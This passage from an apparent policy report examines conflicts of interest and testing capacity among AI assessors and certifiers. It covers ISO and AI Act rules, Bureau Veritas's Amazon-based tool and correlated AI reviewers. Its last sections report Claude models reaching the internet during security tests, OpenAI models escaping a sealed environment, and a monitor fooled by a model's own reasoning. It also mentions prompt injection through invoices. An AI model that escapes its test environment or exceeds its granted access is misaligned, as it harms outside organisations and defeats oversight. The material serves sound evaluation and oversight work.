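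Bias in an AI assessment would also look different. If a dust reading is above the limit, an auditor who wants to please the client has to write down a false number. An AI assessor rarely needs to lie, because it can choose easier test questions, stop attacking the model after two weeks instead of four, or describe a worrying result as outside the agreed scope. Each choice is defensible on its own, and the assessor may sincerely believe in it. Brumadinho is a closer parallel than Gujarat, because the engineers there could report their calculation correctly and still choose which margin to accept. The requirements for most AI are so general that assessors will have many such choices.

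Repeating a test could be easier for AI than for pollution. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of the model and let a second team run the same tests on it. The second team could check whether the first reported its results correctly. To check whether the first team tested thoroughly enough, it would have to design its own tests, which costs about as much as a new assessment.

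The low price of audits in Gujarat was a warning sign visible without an experiment, and low prices could be a warning sign in AI assurance too. If a company charges less for an assessment than the testing would cost, it has probably not done much testing. Readers can check this only if the assessor publishes the fee and the hours worked, or at least describes the tests in enough detail for someone to estimate them.

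The evidence is strong enough to shift the burden of proof to anyone who claims that AI assessors will report fairly even though their clients choose and pay them. They should be able to say what would prevent the behaviour seen in Gujarat, and "we have a reputation to lose" is not a sufficient answer. But the evidence does not justify assuming that any particular AI certificate is false. In Gujarat, 56% of readings really were within the limit, and auditors on the old terms were right about most of the plants, though the regulator could not tell from the reports which ones.

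## Conflicts of interest in AI assurance and the rules against them

The rules for AI assessors are fairly strict about selling advice to the clients they certify. But they let the client choose and pay the assessor, and they barely cover the technology that the assessor uses. Of the six main conflicts of interest in this market, four already occur in practice and two are hypothetical so far:

| Conflict | Example | What the rules do |
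|---|---|---|
| The client chooses and pays the assessor | Normal practice, including for notified bodies | Allow it, but the assessor must manage the risk |
| One group sells both preparation and certification | Bureau Veritas, BSI | Ban it within one company, with looser rules for sister companies |
| The testing tool comes from a company that sells AI | Bureau Veritas's service built on an Amazon tool | Contain no specific rule |
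| Assessors help write the standards they apply | TÜV AI.Lab, BSI | Encourage it |
| A few large developers provide much of the income | Hypothetical for the established companies | Set no numerical limit |
| Assessor and client use the same AI model | Hypothetical | Contain no rule |

### Payment by the client

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifiers of management systems, includes the principle that a client paying for certification is a threat to impartiality, according to *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 4* (2016), a summary from the American accreditation body IAS. But the principles are not requirements, according to the same summary.

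The actual requirements are milder. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces them. A certifier has to identify threats to its impartiality, consult people with an interest in its work, and record how it reduces each threat. Its top management then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The certifier must also examine its sources of income and demonstrate that financial pressure doesn't compromise its impartiality. Under these rules, the companies being certified still pay the certifier, and the managers who judge the remaining risk are also responsible for the certifier's revenue.

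The rules are stricter on individual employees than on the companies they work for. European Accreditation (EA) concluded that a salesperson who earns a commission only if the client passes has a conflict of interest and can't take part in certifying that client. The standard doesn't stop the company from certifying the client, even though the company is in much the same position. A client that passes will pay for yearly audits and later a renewal, while one that fails may go elsewhere.

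ISO/IEC 42006, the additional standard for certifiers of AI management systems, requires certifiers to make another decision that the fee could influence. Before the audit, the client has to report any information it won't show, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can still audit properly, and if it can't, the audit must wait until the client gives access. A certifier that wants to keep the client has a reason to conclude that it can audit without the withheld information.

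Article 31 of the AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. However, in the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, Article 43 lets the provider choose any notified body for an Annex VII assessment. Article 34 also requires notified bodies to avoid unnecessary burdens for providers while keeping the rigour the Act requires. This requirement is sensible for small firms, but a lenient assessor could cite it to justify leaving out almost any test.

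Under the Act, national authorities can demand a notified body's files and restrict or withdraw its designation, and the Commission can do so if a member state fails to act. Notified bodies must also tell each other which certificates they have refused, so a developer that fails with one body can't easily hide this from the next, but this doesn't stop a developer from choosing a lenient body first.

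### Preparation and certification in one group

ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certifiers from selling advice on management systems. Italy's accreditation body, ACCREDIA (2019), reads the ban as applying whether or not the certifier is accredited. The ban covers companies that the certifier controls, but not companies that share its parent. If a related company has advised the client, the standard treats this as a significant threat to impartiality and suggests that the certifier wait two years before certifying.

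ISO/IEC 42006 goes further for AI by barring certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. Certifiers may teach generic public courses, but not courses for a single client. They may assess a client before an audit, but only to settle the audit's scope and the client's readiness for it. They may not recommend specific solutions or carry out the client's internal audits, and the standard expressly forbids them to avoid this rule by calling an internal audit an "inspection" or "assessment".

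In its pre-certification assessment, BSI points out weaknesses that could prevent certification, which is close to giving advice. If BSI tells a client that it has no record of who approves new AI systems, that is a finding about readiness, but telling the client which approval procedure to adopt would be advice. Because a good finding often makes the solution obvious, an accreditation body would have to read the reports to know whether BSI, or any other certifier, is giving advice.

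For product certification, ISO/IEC 17065 similarly bars a certifier from advising clients on the products it certifies. Article 31 of the AI Act bars notified bodies from developing or marketing high-risk AI, and from offering consultancy that might conflict with their independence. Under Article 33, subsidiaries and subcontractors that do part of an assessment must meet the same conditions. But the Act doesn't define consultancy, and neither article mentions sister companies. An authority could still object to a sister company's advice under the general duty to safeguard independence.

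Bureau Veritas is large enough for this gap to matter. Its cybersecurity business sells an AI assessment that identifies where clients fall short of ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act. Bureau Veritas' *Responsible AI Assessment* says many clients then hire the company to help them improve or prepare for formal audits. Another part of the group, Bureau Veritas Certification, certifies management systems. Bureau Veritas' *Impartiality Statement* says internal and external committees monitor conflicts of interest there. If the two businesses are separate companies under one parent, the main safeguard for a client that wants both services is the two-year wait between consulting and certification. The standard for certification bodies describes this wait as a recognised way to reduce the threat to impartiality, which is weaker than an outright ban.

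### Bureau Veritas's service built on an Amazon tool

On 1 April 2026, Bureau Veritas (2026) announced an "independent" audit of AI systems for large and mid-sized European companies. It developed the audit with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Auditors review documents, test the system and visit the site, then report on how mature the client's AI is in eight areas, including security, fairness and human control. An AWS tool, AI Risk Intelligence (AIRI), automates the document review and testing, which shortens an audit from several weeks to a few days.

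AWS's *Can your governance keep pace with your AI ambitions?* describes how AIRI works. For each requirement, the tool extracts the criteria from a standard, collects evidence from the client's documents and settings, and assesses whether the evidence meets the criteria. It repeats each evaluation several times and refers it to a human if the results vary. Repeating the evaluation catches inconsistent judgements, but not a mistake that the tool makes every time.

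Amazon has several interests in the outcome:

- It develops its own AI models and sells AI services through AWS, according to Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).
- AIRI matches each of its recommendations to AWS products that could close the gap.
- Amazon is also a client. Bureau Veritas' *The trusted compliance partner to Amazon UK* offers it inspections and certification through a dedicated team.

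Some of these interests favour harsh reports, because a company that sells remedies gains from finding problems, and so does Bureau Veritas if clients hire it for the follow-up work. In AWS's own example, an AI assistant passed only slightly more than half of the controls and had 15 findings of critical or high severity. AIRI might report too many gaps that an AWS product closes, or overlook weaknesses common in AWS's own services, but there is no public evidence of either. An outsider with access could check by running AIRI on two equivalent systems, one hosted by AWS and one by a competitor, and comparing the findings.

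Bureau Veritas has adapted the tool to its own audits, and its auditors make all critical decisions. This is a safeguard if they have time to question the tool's findings, but they have less time for that in an audit of a few days than in one of several weeks. The company's marketing is also inconsistent about what clients get. The company says on its web page that the assessment doesn't replace certification, but its factsheet for the same service, *Turn EU AI Compliance into a Competitive Advantage*, promises a "credible third-party certification report".

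The rules on impartiality hardly apply to this service, because its report is neither an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate nor a notified body's certificate. They would apply if Bureau Veritas used AIRI to issue either certificate, but they might not restrict that use much, because licensing software is probably not outsourcing or subcontracting if the assessor's own staff run it. If it did count as either, ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers to outsource any part of an ISO/IEC 42001 certification, and the AI Act requires a subcontractor to be as independent as the notified body, which would be difficult for a company that develops AI.

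A notified body must also be independent of the provider's competitors, and Amazon competes with many AI developers. A strict reading would bar notified bodies from using the tool to assess products that compete with Amazon's. It would also rule out most large testing companies, because their clients compete with each other. Bureau Veritas, for example, has certified more than 80,000 companies. Authorities will probably read the rule more narrowly, but they would do better to issue specific guidance on tools.

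### Assessors who write the standards

The AI Act requires notified bodies to take part in European standards work, or at least keep up with it. TÜV AI.Lab contributes to such standards. BSI audits companies against ISO/IEC 42001. As Britain's national standards body, it also publishes and sells *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), which sets the rules for auditors like its own.

Assessors could use this influence to write rules that are easy on themselves or that keep newcomers out. ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't seem easy on assessors, since its limits on advice and outsourcing are stricter than those in the general standard. But it requires a lead auditor to have gained experience in audits supervised by someone who has already conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until the end of 2027, three information-security audits can count instead. Established certifiers have plenty of people with that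 background, whereas a specialist evaluator would probably have to recruit them.

The requirement also makes sense, because nobody should lead an audit without having worked on one before. Under the AI Act, assessors can sit on the committees, but the people who draft standards are meant to ensure a balanced representation of interests. Publishing each committee member's employer and voting record would make that balance easier to check.

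### Income from a few large developers

A company with as many clients as Bureau Veritas won't soon depend on one AI developer for its income. Neither ISO/IEC 17021-1 nor the AI Act limits the share of income an assessor may get from one client. ACCREDIA (2020) treats a certifier with a single or dominant client as a risk, and responds by putting it under closer surveillance and examining its finances. Brundage and colleagues want a numerical limit on the share of income that frontier AI auditors may get from one client.

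Such a limit would do little if it applied to a whole group. The TÜV SÜD engineer at Brumadinho feared losing Vale's contract, although the group earned billions elsewhere. Suppose a testing group with €6.5 billion in revenue has an AI unit with sales of €5 million, and €1 million of that comes from one developer. That is less than 0.02% of the group's revenue but 20% of the unit's. The unit's manager might lose staff if the developer left, so the limit should apply to the unit that does the work.

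ISO/IEC 42006 requires a certifier's liability cover to be in proportion to its clients' turnover, so a certifier that takes on a very large developer needs more insurance or reserves. This makes the client less profitable, but it doesn't make the certifier more willing to refuse a certificate.

### When auditor and client use the same model

Audit firms increasingly use AI to examine their clients' AI. If both sides use the same model, the auditor's tool may miss the client system's errors. For example, hidden instructions in an invoice that trick a company's purchasing agent could also trick the auditor's agent when it reads the same invoice. There is no known documented case of an assessor using the same model as its client. AWS doesn't name the model behind AIRI, so outsiders can't tell whether this happens in Bureau Veritas's audits.

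Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, show how much more often two reviewers can miss the same fault when they share a weakness. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same fault 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), both miss it 5.5% of the time.

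For larger groups, they use a formula from survey statistics. The average result of *n* independent reviewers varies less as *n* grows. If every pair of reviewers has a correlation of *r*, the average varies more than it would with independent reviewers, by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. Dividing *n* by this factor gives the number of independent reviewers whose average would be just as reliable:

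effective opinions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five auditors with *r* = 0.5 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 5/3, or about 1.7, independent auditors. A hundred would be equivalent to 1.98, and adding more could never raise the figure above two. A report that "five separate AI reviewers found no fault" could therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reviewers.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families counted as only about two independent votes. If every pair of judges is equally correlated, that implies a correlation of about 0.44. The judges were scoring text rather than auditing, so the figure for audits may differ. Human auditors who attended the same course and use the same checklist will also share some blind spots.

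### A scale for independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose to grade each audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on three questions, instead of just calling it independent:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What technology does it share with the client? | Could someone have altered the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, safeguards and tools | Yes: it is the system's own account |
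| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Another version of the model, with shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Yes: the operator or provider can rewrite the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the client hires and pays | Another vendor's model and tools, at most a shared cloud | Not afterwards: an outside witness would expose changes |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared AI component | Not beforehand either: protected hardware produces the records |

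An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because someone who wants an undeserved pass needs only one weak point. An auditor appointed by a regulator still gets 0 overall if it runs the client's own model or relies on the system's account of itself. If nobody discloses which model the auditor uses, the technology grade can't exceed 1, so on the published information, the automated part of Bureau Veritas's service would get at most 1.

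The two researchers also built a numerical model of the scale. In it, an outside firm that uses the same family of AI models as its client does much worse than an internal team with different technology and secure records. The result depends on values they assumed rather than measured, so it isn't evidence about real audits. But it illustrates that hiring an outsider doesn't help much if the outsider misses the same problems as the client.

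The numerical model also shows a weakness in the scale. The internal team gets a grade of only 1, yet in the worst case it catches more faults than an audit with grades of 2, 2 and 2. Because the overall grade is the lowest of the three, it does not reflect how strength on one question can make up for weakness on another. Readers should therefore see all three grades. Even three high grades show only that the audit was independent, not that the auditor asked the right questions or examined the whole system.

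### How a notified body scores

Ghanem and Al-Bander give notified bodies a 3 for control and the internal control procedure a 1. The 3 contradicts their own definitions. Their published decision rule gives a 2 to a separate organisation paid by the client, and the provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, although the body does have enforceable access under Annex VII. The 1 for internal control is correct only if a second team does the checking, because developers who check their own work get a 0.

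Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest provisional minimum grades for control of 2 in high-risk uses and 3 in safety-critical ones. An ordinary notified body would meet the first minimum but not the second. A public authority that assesses face recognition for the police comes closer to a 3. If the Commission appoints a notified body and the developer pays, the assessment falls between 2 and 3, and the scale has no grade for it.

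Changing who pays for an assessment might not raise its overall grade. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs automatically, but it doesn't require that the logs be protected against later changes. If a notified body bases its verdict on such logs, the evidence gets a 1, and so does the whole assessment. The body would improve its grade more by running its own tests and securing the results than by changing who pays. This is one of the better arguments for using the scale, because most of the debate is about money.

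### Britain's plan for a profession

The British government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance aims to build a profession for the people who do the work, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. Belonging to a profession could give an auditor a reason to refuse to sign off that outweighs the client's contract. The engineer at Brumadinho might have acted differently if he could have lost his licence for signing.

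This works only if auditors must be members of the profession to get work and a professional body investigates complaints, and a voluntary code provides neither. It also doesn't change who pays the auditor, or whether auditor and client use the same AI model. Other British guidance leaves the same questions open. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the risk management toolkit for public-sector AI, published in September 2026, recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team" without specifying how independent they must be. Under that wording, a colleague from another department who uses the same AI model would qualify.

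### Comparing the remedies

Lawmakers have several ways to reduce these conflicts, and the EU's rules for AI use only some of them:

| Remedy | Use in the EU's rules for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees, from which a fund pays assessors | None | The client can still choose a lenient assessor |
| Assignment by a regulator | Only for a few systems, such as those the Commission supervises | The regulator has to know which assessors are competent |
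| Rotation of assessors | None | Each new assessor has to learn the system |
| Limits on other services | Bans on consultancy | Sister companies can still give advice |
| Re-checks of finished assessments | Authorities can demand files, but need not repeat tests | Good re-checks are expensive |
| Public registers | A list of notified bodies and their tasks | Clients can use them to find lenient assessors |

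The Gujarat trial supports pooled fees, random assignment and re-checks as a combination, but does not show that any one of them would work alone. It gives less support to rotation, since Gujarat already had a rotation rule and false reports were common anyway. A client that must change assessors can choose another lenient one. Rotation could still reduce overfamiliarity between assessors and clients. Certificates for AI systems in Annex III last at most four years, so the natural time to change assessors would be at renewal.

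For compulsory assessments, the best place to start seems to be having an authority assign the assessor and arrange re-checks. Few biometric systems will need a notified body, so the authority could assign each one at random to a body designated for that technology. It could then have a second team repeat some of the tests. That team would need different tools, since the same software could repeat the same mistake. Assignment could cause delays because developers couldn't look for a body with free capacity, so the authority would have to take queues into account.

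Limits on other services are easier to improve because the rules already exist. Lawmakers could extend the ban on consultancy to the whole corporate group, at least for clients that the group certifies. Small firms could then no longer buy advice and a certificate from the same group, but they could still buy the advice elsewhere.

No regulator can assign assessors for voluntary seals and maturity reports, because clients don't have to buy them. A public register could do more here by listing, for each report, who chose and paid the assessor, the fee and hours worked, the tools and models used, and where the evidence came from. Readers could then work out most of the three grades themselves. ISO/IEC 17021-1 currently requires certifiers to disclose little more than a certificate's status and scope, and only on request.

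The AI Act requires notified bodies to report refusals to their authority and to other notified bodies, but it doesn't require anyone to publish them. Publishing refusal rates would help readers notice a body that almost never refuses, although the figures would leave out clients who withdraw before a refusal. However, as long as developers choose their own assessors, they could also use the rates to find the body that refuses least often.

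## Can the companies test advanced AI?

Established testing companies can test an AI system that does one defined job, and TÜV AUSTRIA has published a sound method for doing so. There is much less evidence that they can test frontier models. Several of the companies attack clients' chatbots to find weak spots, but none appears to have published results for a named frontier model. Testing such a model takes deep access, specialist staff, a lot of computing power and a test environment that the model can't get out of. In 2026 even leading AI developers had serious trouble with test environments.

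### How TÜV AUSTRIA tests a system with one job

Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, explain the method behind TÜV AUSTRIA's TRUSTED AI certificate. They work for TÜV AUSTRIA and its partners in the scheme. One of their examples is a system that examines photographs of painted metal parts for scratches. In outline, an assessment of it would go like this:

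1. The developer defines the use: which machine makes the parts, which sizes and colours are acceptable, and what resolution the photographs need. The definition also says how to draw a sample of parts, so that someone else could repeat the test.
2. The developer sets minimum performance requirements based on the risks, for example that the system must judge more than 90% of parts correctly.
3. Assessors check where the data came from and whether the test photographs are new to the system.
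4. The system judges a random sample of parts, and a statistical test estimates whether a good result could be luck.
5. Assessors review software security, data protection, the plan for monitoring the system in use, and what happens when it fails.

The sampling rule in the first step can change the result substantially. Suppose 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red, and the system judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. It scores 80% on a random sample of production, but 50% on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. Both figures are correct, and a factory that paints most of its parts red needs to know which one the certificate refers to.

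The third step catches mistakes that make a system look better than it is. Schweighofer and colleagues report finding images from the same video in both the training data and the test data, so the test partly measured memorization. In other cases, developers had used image filters to imitate difficult operating conditions instead of photographing them, or had tested a system meant for all of Europe only on data from German-speaking countries. An assessor who read only the developer's summary of its results would miss all of these mistakes.

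Their example for the fourth step requires 90% accuracy. A system that judges 94 of 100 parts correctly does not pass, because a system with a true accuracy of only 90% would do at least that well about 12% of the time, and the method normally accepts only a 5% risk of passing such a system. A system that judges 188 of 200 parts correctly also scores 94% but passes, because a system with 90% accuracy would do at least that well only about 3% of the time. With 100 parts, a system needs at least 96 correct answers to pass.

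This is a proper test of a product. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), an earlier paper on the same method, describes the certificate as the only one then on sale that covered the finished product's quality as well as the development process. The whole procedure takes three to four months, according to TÜV AUSTRIA.

TÜV AUSTRIA says on its website that its certification is "limited to supervised learning models", which learn from examples with known correct answers. Schweighofer and colleagues leave general-purpose models without a specific intended use to future work. Their method needs a defined use from which to draw a sample. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) points out that TÜV AUSTRIA's full list of requirements is not public, so other auditors can't use it and outsiders can't judge how strict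 it is. No accreditation body has approved the scheme.

### What 300 tests without a failure show

The same statistics show how much testing a claim about safety requires. Suppose an assessor runs 300 independent tests and sees no failures. If the system really failed in 1% of cases, it would pass each test with a probability of 0.99, and all 300 with a probability of

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

If an AI system passes 300 tests without a failure, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%, because a system that failed 1% of the time would have just under a 5% chance of passing them all. As a rule of thumb, the number of tests needed is three divided by the failure rate the assessor wants to rule out. Ruling out one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. If the system fails one test,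 the assessor needs about 475 tests instead of 300 to support the same 1% claim.

The result applies only to cases like those tested. If the assessor took all 300 photographs under factory lighting, the result doesn't cover performance in daylight. The tests also have to be independent of one another. An assessor who asks a chatbot 30 questions in ten wordings each has run 300 tests, but these may provide little more evidence than 30 would, because a chatbot that answers a question correctly in one wording will probably do so in most others.

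Attackers cause a further problem because they don't behave like a random sample. If one attempt in 200 gets a chatbot to ignore its restrictions, an assessor who makes 300 random attempts has a 22% chance of seeing them all fail and reporting a clean result. An attacker who makes 1,000 random attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and a skilled attacker would learn from each failure and need fewer. Security testers therefore search for the worst case instead of estimating an average.

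Updates make statistical testing harder still. Schweighofer and colleagues note that repeating the test on each new version gives a bad system more chances to pass by luck. If each of 20 inadequate versions has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

One proposed remedy is to divide the 5% risk of approving an inadequate version among the planned versions in advance. A developer that plans five versions could allot one percentage point to each. The first version then has to pass at the stricter level of 1%. If it passes, the second may use its own point and the first one's, so it is tested at 2%. If the first fails, its point is lost and the second is tested at 1%. This limits the total risk to 5%, but a stricter level requires more data. At the 1% level, an assessor needs about 460 tests without a failure instead of 300.

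### Attacks on chatbots

The companies' tests of language models are closer to computer security work than to TÜV AUSTRIA's method. TÜV Rheinland runs its penetration tests either with no inside knowledge of the client's system ("black box") or with some ("grey box"). TÜV SÜD sells a similar service, in which it agrees on goals, gathers information, attacks the system, analyses the results and discusses them with the client. It bases the attacks on public guides such as the OWASP Top 10, a list of common weaknesses in software that uses language models.

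SGS offers the widest range of tests. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* measures a model's answers against agreed criteria, and is for companies that have adapted a language model to their own purposes. Intertek, a British testing company, has sold attack exercises and independent performance checks as part of an AI programme since June 2025.

These services are useful because a bank chatbot that reveals customers' data is an urgent problem, however capable the underlying model is. But they mostly examine how a client has built and protected an application. A frontier evaluation also tests what the model itself could do, either on its own initiative or when someone is determined to misuse it. Testers who work from a public list of weaknesses will reliably find the known ones, but a new model's most worrying abilities may not be on any list.

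None of these companies appears to have published which models it tested or what it found. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a report on a client's weak spots would help attackers. But a testing company doesn't need a client to show its skill. Anyone can download open-weight models or pay to use the leading chatbots. A company could test one of these, tell the developer about any dangerous findings, and then publish its methods and results. The lack of published tests doesn't prove that the companies are incapable, but it leaves buyers and lawmakers with only the companies' own descriptions.

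There is also no finished international standard for these tests. SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) lists a part on systems that answer written prompts as still under development in January. That part will combine quality checks with simulated attacks. Until it is ready, two companies could follow their own procedures correctly and still reach different verdicts on the same chatbot. Brundage and colleagues use the term inter-rater reliability for how far different auditors reach the same conclusions from the same evidence. No testing company seems to have published a measurement of this for AI.

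### A specification for testing tools

Assessors increasingly use software to test software, so somebody also has to check the tools. In February, Germany's national standards body, DIN (2026), published DIN SPEC 92006, a specification for AI testing tools. It requires a tool to do what its maker intended, give correct and reproducible results, protect them against loss and falsification, and let others trace how it produced them. It also introduces "AI testing tool cards", short descriptions of what a tool tests, which data and techniques it uses, and how much access to the model it needs.

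A buyer could learn a lot from such a card. For instance, if a tool works only through a chatbot's ordinary interface, its user can't claim to have examined anything inside the model. *DIN SPEC 92006* (Kaharova, Komenda and colleagues, 2026) traces the work to a gap identified in 2022 in Germany's roadmap for AI standards. A temporary consortium wrote the document, which is quicker than developing a full standard.

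According to DIN, the specification doesn't cover tools that check an AI system's documentation, so it would not apply to the document review that Amazon's tool does for Bureau Veritas. It also excludes tests of AI that affects safety at work, although the established companies have the most experience in factories. A tool can also meet every requirement and still be used for the wrong test. A program that asks a model the same 500 harmless questions every time gives reproducible results, but those results are little help in predicting what the model would do for a criminal.

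### What a frontier evaluation requires

An assessor of a frontier model needs five things that an inspector of lifts, or even of chatbots, can often do without:

- Deep access. Besides the model's answers, it helps to see its written reasoning and its logits, the raw scores from which it picks each word. These can reveal that a refusal was a close call. The assessor also needs a version with some safeguards switched off.
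- Skilled prompting. If a model fails at a task, the tester may simply have asked badly. A weak tester therefore makes a dangerous model look safe.
- Long agent tasks. Modern models work alone for hours, so short questions miss much of what they can do.
- Computing power, because the assessor has to run such tasks many times.
- Secure test environments, because a test of dangerous abilities may lead the model to use them.

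Long tasks are especially demanding to test when the statistics require many runs. Suppose one task takes an agent 20 hours and the assessor wants 300 independent runs. Done one after another, the runs would take 6,000 hours, or 250 days. Running 100 copies at once would reduce this to two and a half days, but the assessor would then need 100 separate, properly sealed environments and a way to check 6,000 hours of records for unexpected behaviour.

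The tests also quickly become too easy. METR's best-known measurement is a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. According to METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff*, this test was close to saturation in 2026, meaning the best models were solving nearly all of it, and METR was building a replacement. A company that tests frontier AI therefore has to do research continuously, whereas one that inspects pressure vessels can use the same standard for years. METR has also advertised for an engineer just to manage its cloud services and the software that runs its evaluations.

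### Test environments that leaked

The need for secure environments became obvious in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic reported a fourth case in September. In all four, the instructions told the model it had no internet access, but someone had left a connection open by mistake.

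One outside evaluation partner built all four exercises, so these cases don't show that Anthropic's own engineers left the connection open. But Anthropic used the exercises regularly before releasing models and didn't notice the fault. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself. It also found configuration mistakes in its own test environments, some of which models had used without harming any outside system.

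The mistakes were also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and missed a set of runs with internet access. It found these in August while collecting material for METR's independent investigation. They included the fourth incident, which dated from January. A later search of about 481 million records found no further cases as serious. Each of the runs involved lasted 10 to 34 hours, far longer than a person could comfortably watch.

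Two other incidents that summer had different causes. In one, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test. In the other, OpenAI's models got out of a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw.

Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced security safeguards to follow a set of rules:

- isolate the test from the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation
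- let the model itself look for ways out first, under close human supervision
- check that the task can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task may look for solutions elsewhere
- state in the instructions what the model may and may not do
- monitor each run live and stop it if the model goes beyond its task

Much of this should suit the established testing companies. They routinely check the equipment before each test, write down the limits and assume that the object may fail violently. For example, engineers prefer water to gas for the proof test of a pressure vessel partly because water releases far less energy if the vessel bursts. The incidents at Anthropic came partly from neglecting precautions like these, and a firm with a century of practice in them might have prevented the incidents.

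But discipline would not have been enough at OpenAI, because a checklist can't include a flaw that nobody knows about. Finding such a flaw takes people or models that are as good at breaking into systems as the model being tested. The assessor also has to doubt what the model writes about its situation. When Anthropic tested a new monitoring program on the records of its most worrying incident, the program would have missed the incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on the model's own reasoning.

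### Staff, pay and published results

The established companies publish their total staff, but we found no figure for how many people at SGS, Bureau Veritas, DEKRA, BSI or any TÜV company can test a frontier model. The closest figure is for TÜV AI.Lab, which a company directory lists as having 11 to 50 employees. The directory is a weak source, and its figure presumably includes managers and administrators.

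The specialists are more open:

| Organisation | Relevant staff | Money | Pay for technical staff | Published frontier results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜV Rheinland | No figure found; 27,000 in all | AI budget not found | Not found | None found |
| TÜV SÜD | No figure found; about 30,000 in all | €3.6 million to start one AI venture, shared with a partner | Not found | None found |
| TÜV AI.Lab | 11 to 50 employees | Not found | Not found | None found |
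| METR | 27 technical staff | About $71 million in commitments raised in six months | $286,000 to $503,000 | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 | Yes |

The TÜV SÜD figure is for AI Procured, a Singapore venture that helps companies choose AI products. TÜV SÜD and its partner FutureLabs Ventures put up the money jointly for a first product, so the figure doesn't show TÜV SÜD's total spending on AI. The UK AI Security Institute's budget is for one year, and the institute also has priority access to British public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion.

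METR's small team shows that headcount isn't the main obstacle. TÜV AI.Lab might already employ about as many people, though probably with different skills. Money shouldn't be decisive either. Thirty specialists in the middle of METR's advertised pay range would cost about $12 million a year in salaries, roughly 1% of SGS's adjusted operating income in 2025. A large testing company could afford this if it expected enough paying clients, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models.

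### Could they hire the people?

The companies can hire people with the AI skills they may lack, as they did when they moved from boilers to electronics. They wouldn't have to write all the software themselves, since the UK AI Security Institute gives away its main evaluation program, Inspect, which METR also uses. AI specialists are harder to get. METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", so a testing company would have to pay its specialists several times what it probably pays most inspectors.

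UK AISI has managed to recruit staff even though, according to its *Expression of Interest*, most of its offers are well below METR's lowest advertised salary. In return, it offers access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, freedom to do research and influence on government policy. A testing company could easily match the salaries, but it could offer the rest only if developers or lawmakers gave it a role in frontier testing. It therefore needs that role to attract the staff who would make it qualified for the work.

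Recent job advertisements suggest that the companies are hiring mainly for work other than testing advanced AI. TÜV UK's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS) Lead Auditor* is a freelance job auditing companies against ISO/IEC 42001. In autumn 2026, BSI advertised a one-year contract to lead on AI regulation and certification. Neither job involves testing models, and both suit companies that expect to sell certificates. Two advertisements are too few to establish a whole industry's plans, but they are consistent with its present business, in which most demand is for audits.

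### Partnerships

The companies have gained expertise mostly through partnerships. In April 2023, LatticeFlow (2023), a software firm that helps developers improve their models, announced that it would provide AI safety assessments with DEKRA. A few months earlier, DEKRA had founded a joint venture, CertifAI, with PwC Germany and the city of Hamburg to test individual AI products. CertifAI then partnered with LatticeFlow to use its technology for assessments. SGS (2026) has a similar arrangement with Nvidia's inspection lab.

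A testing company can acquire a good tool within months by partnering with a specialist firm, but the partnership makes it competent only if its own staff can tell when the tool is wrong. If the specialist designs the tests, runs them and interprets the results, the testing company contributes its name, its insurance and its experience with accreditation. Buyers may still value those, but they can infer little from the name on the certificate about who understood the model. The testing company needs at least a few people who could design a different test and notice if its results disagreed with the specialist's.

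None of the known partnerships is with a frontier-model specialist such as METR. Such a partnership could work well, with the specialist designing and running the tests and the testing company checking the test environment, keeping the records and making sure testers returned after an update. The two could use Anthropic's rules for outside testers as a list of tasks to divide.

### Dividing the work

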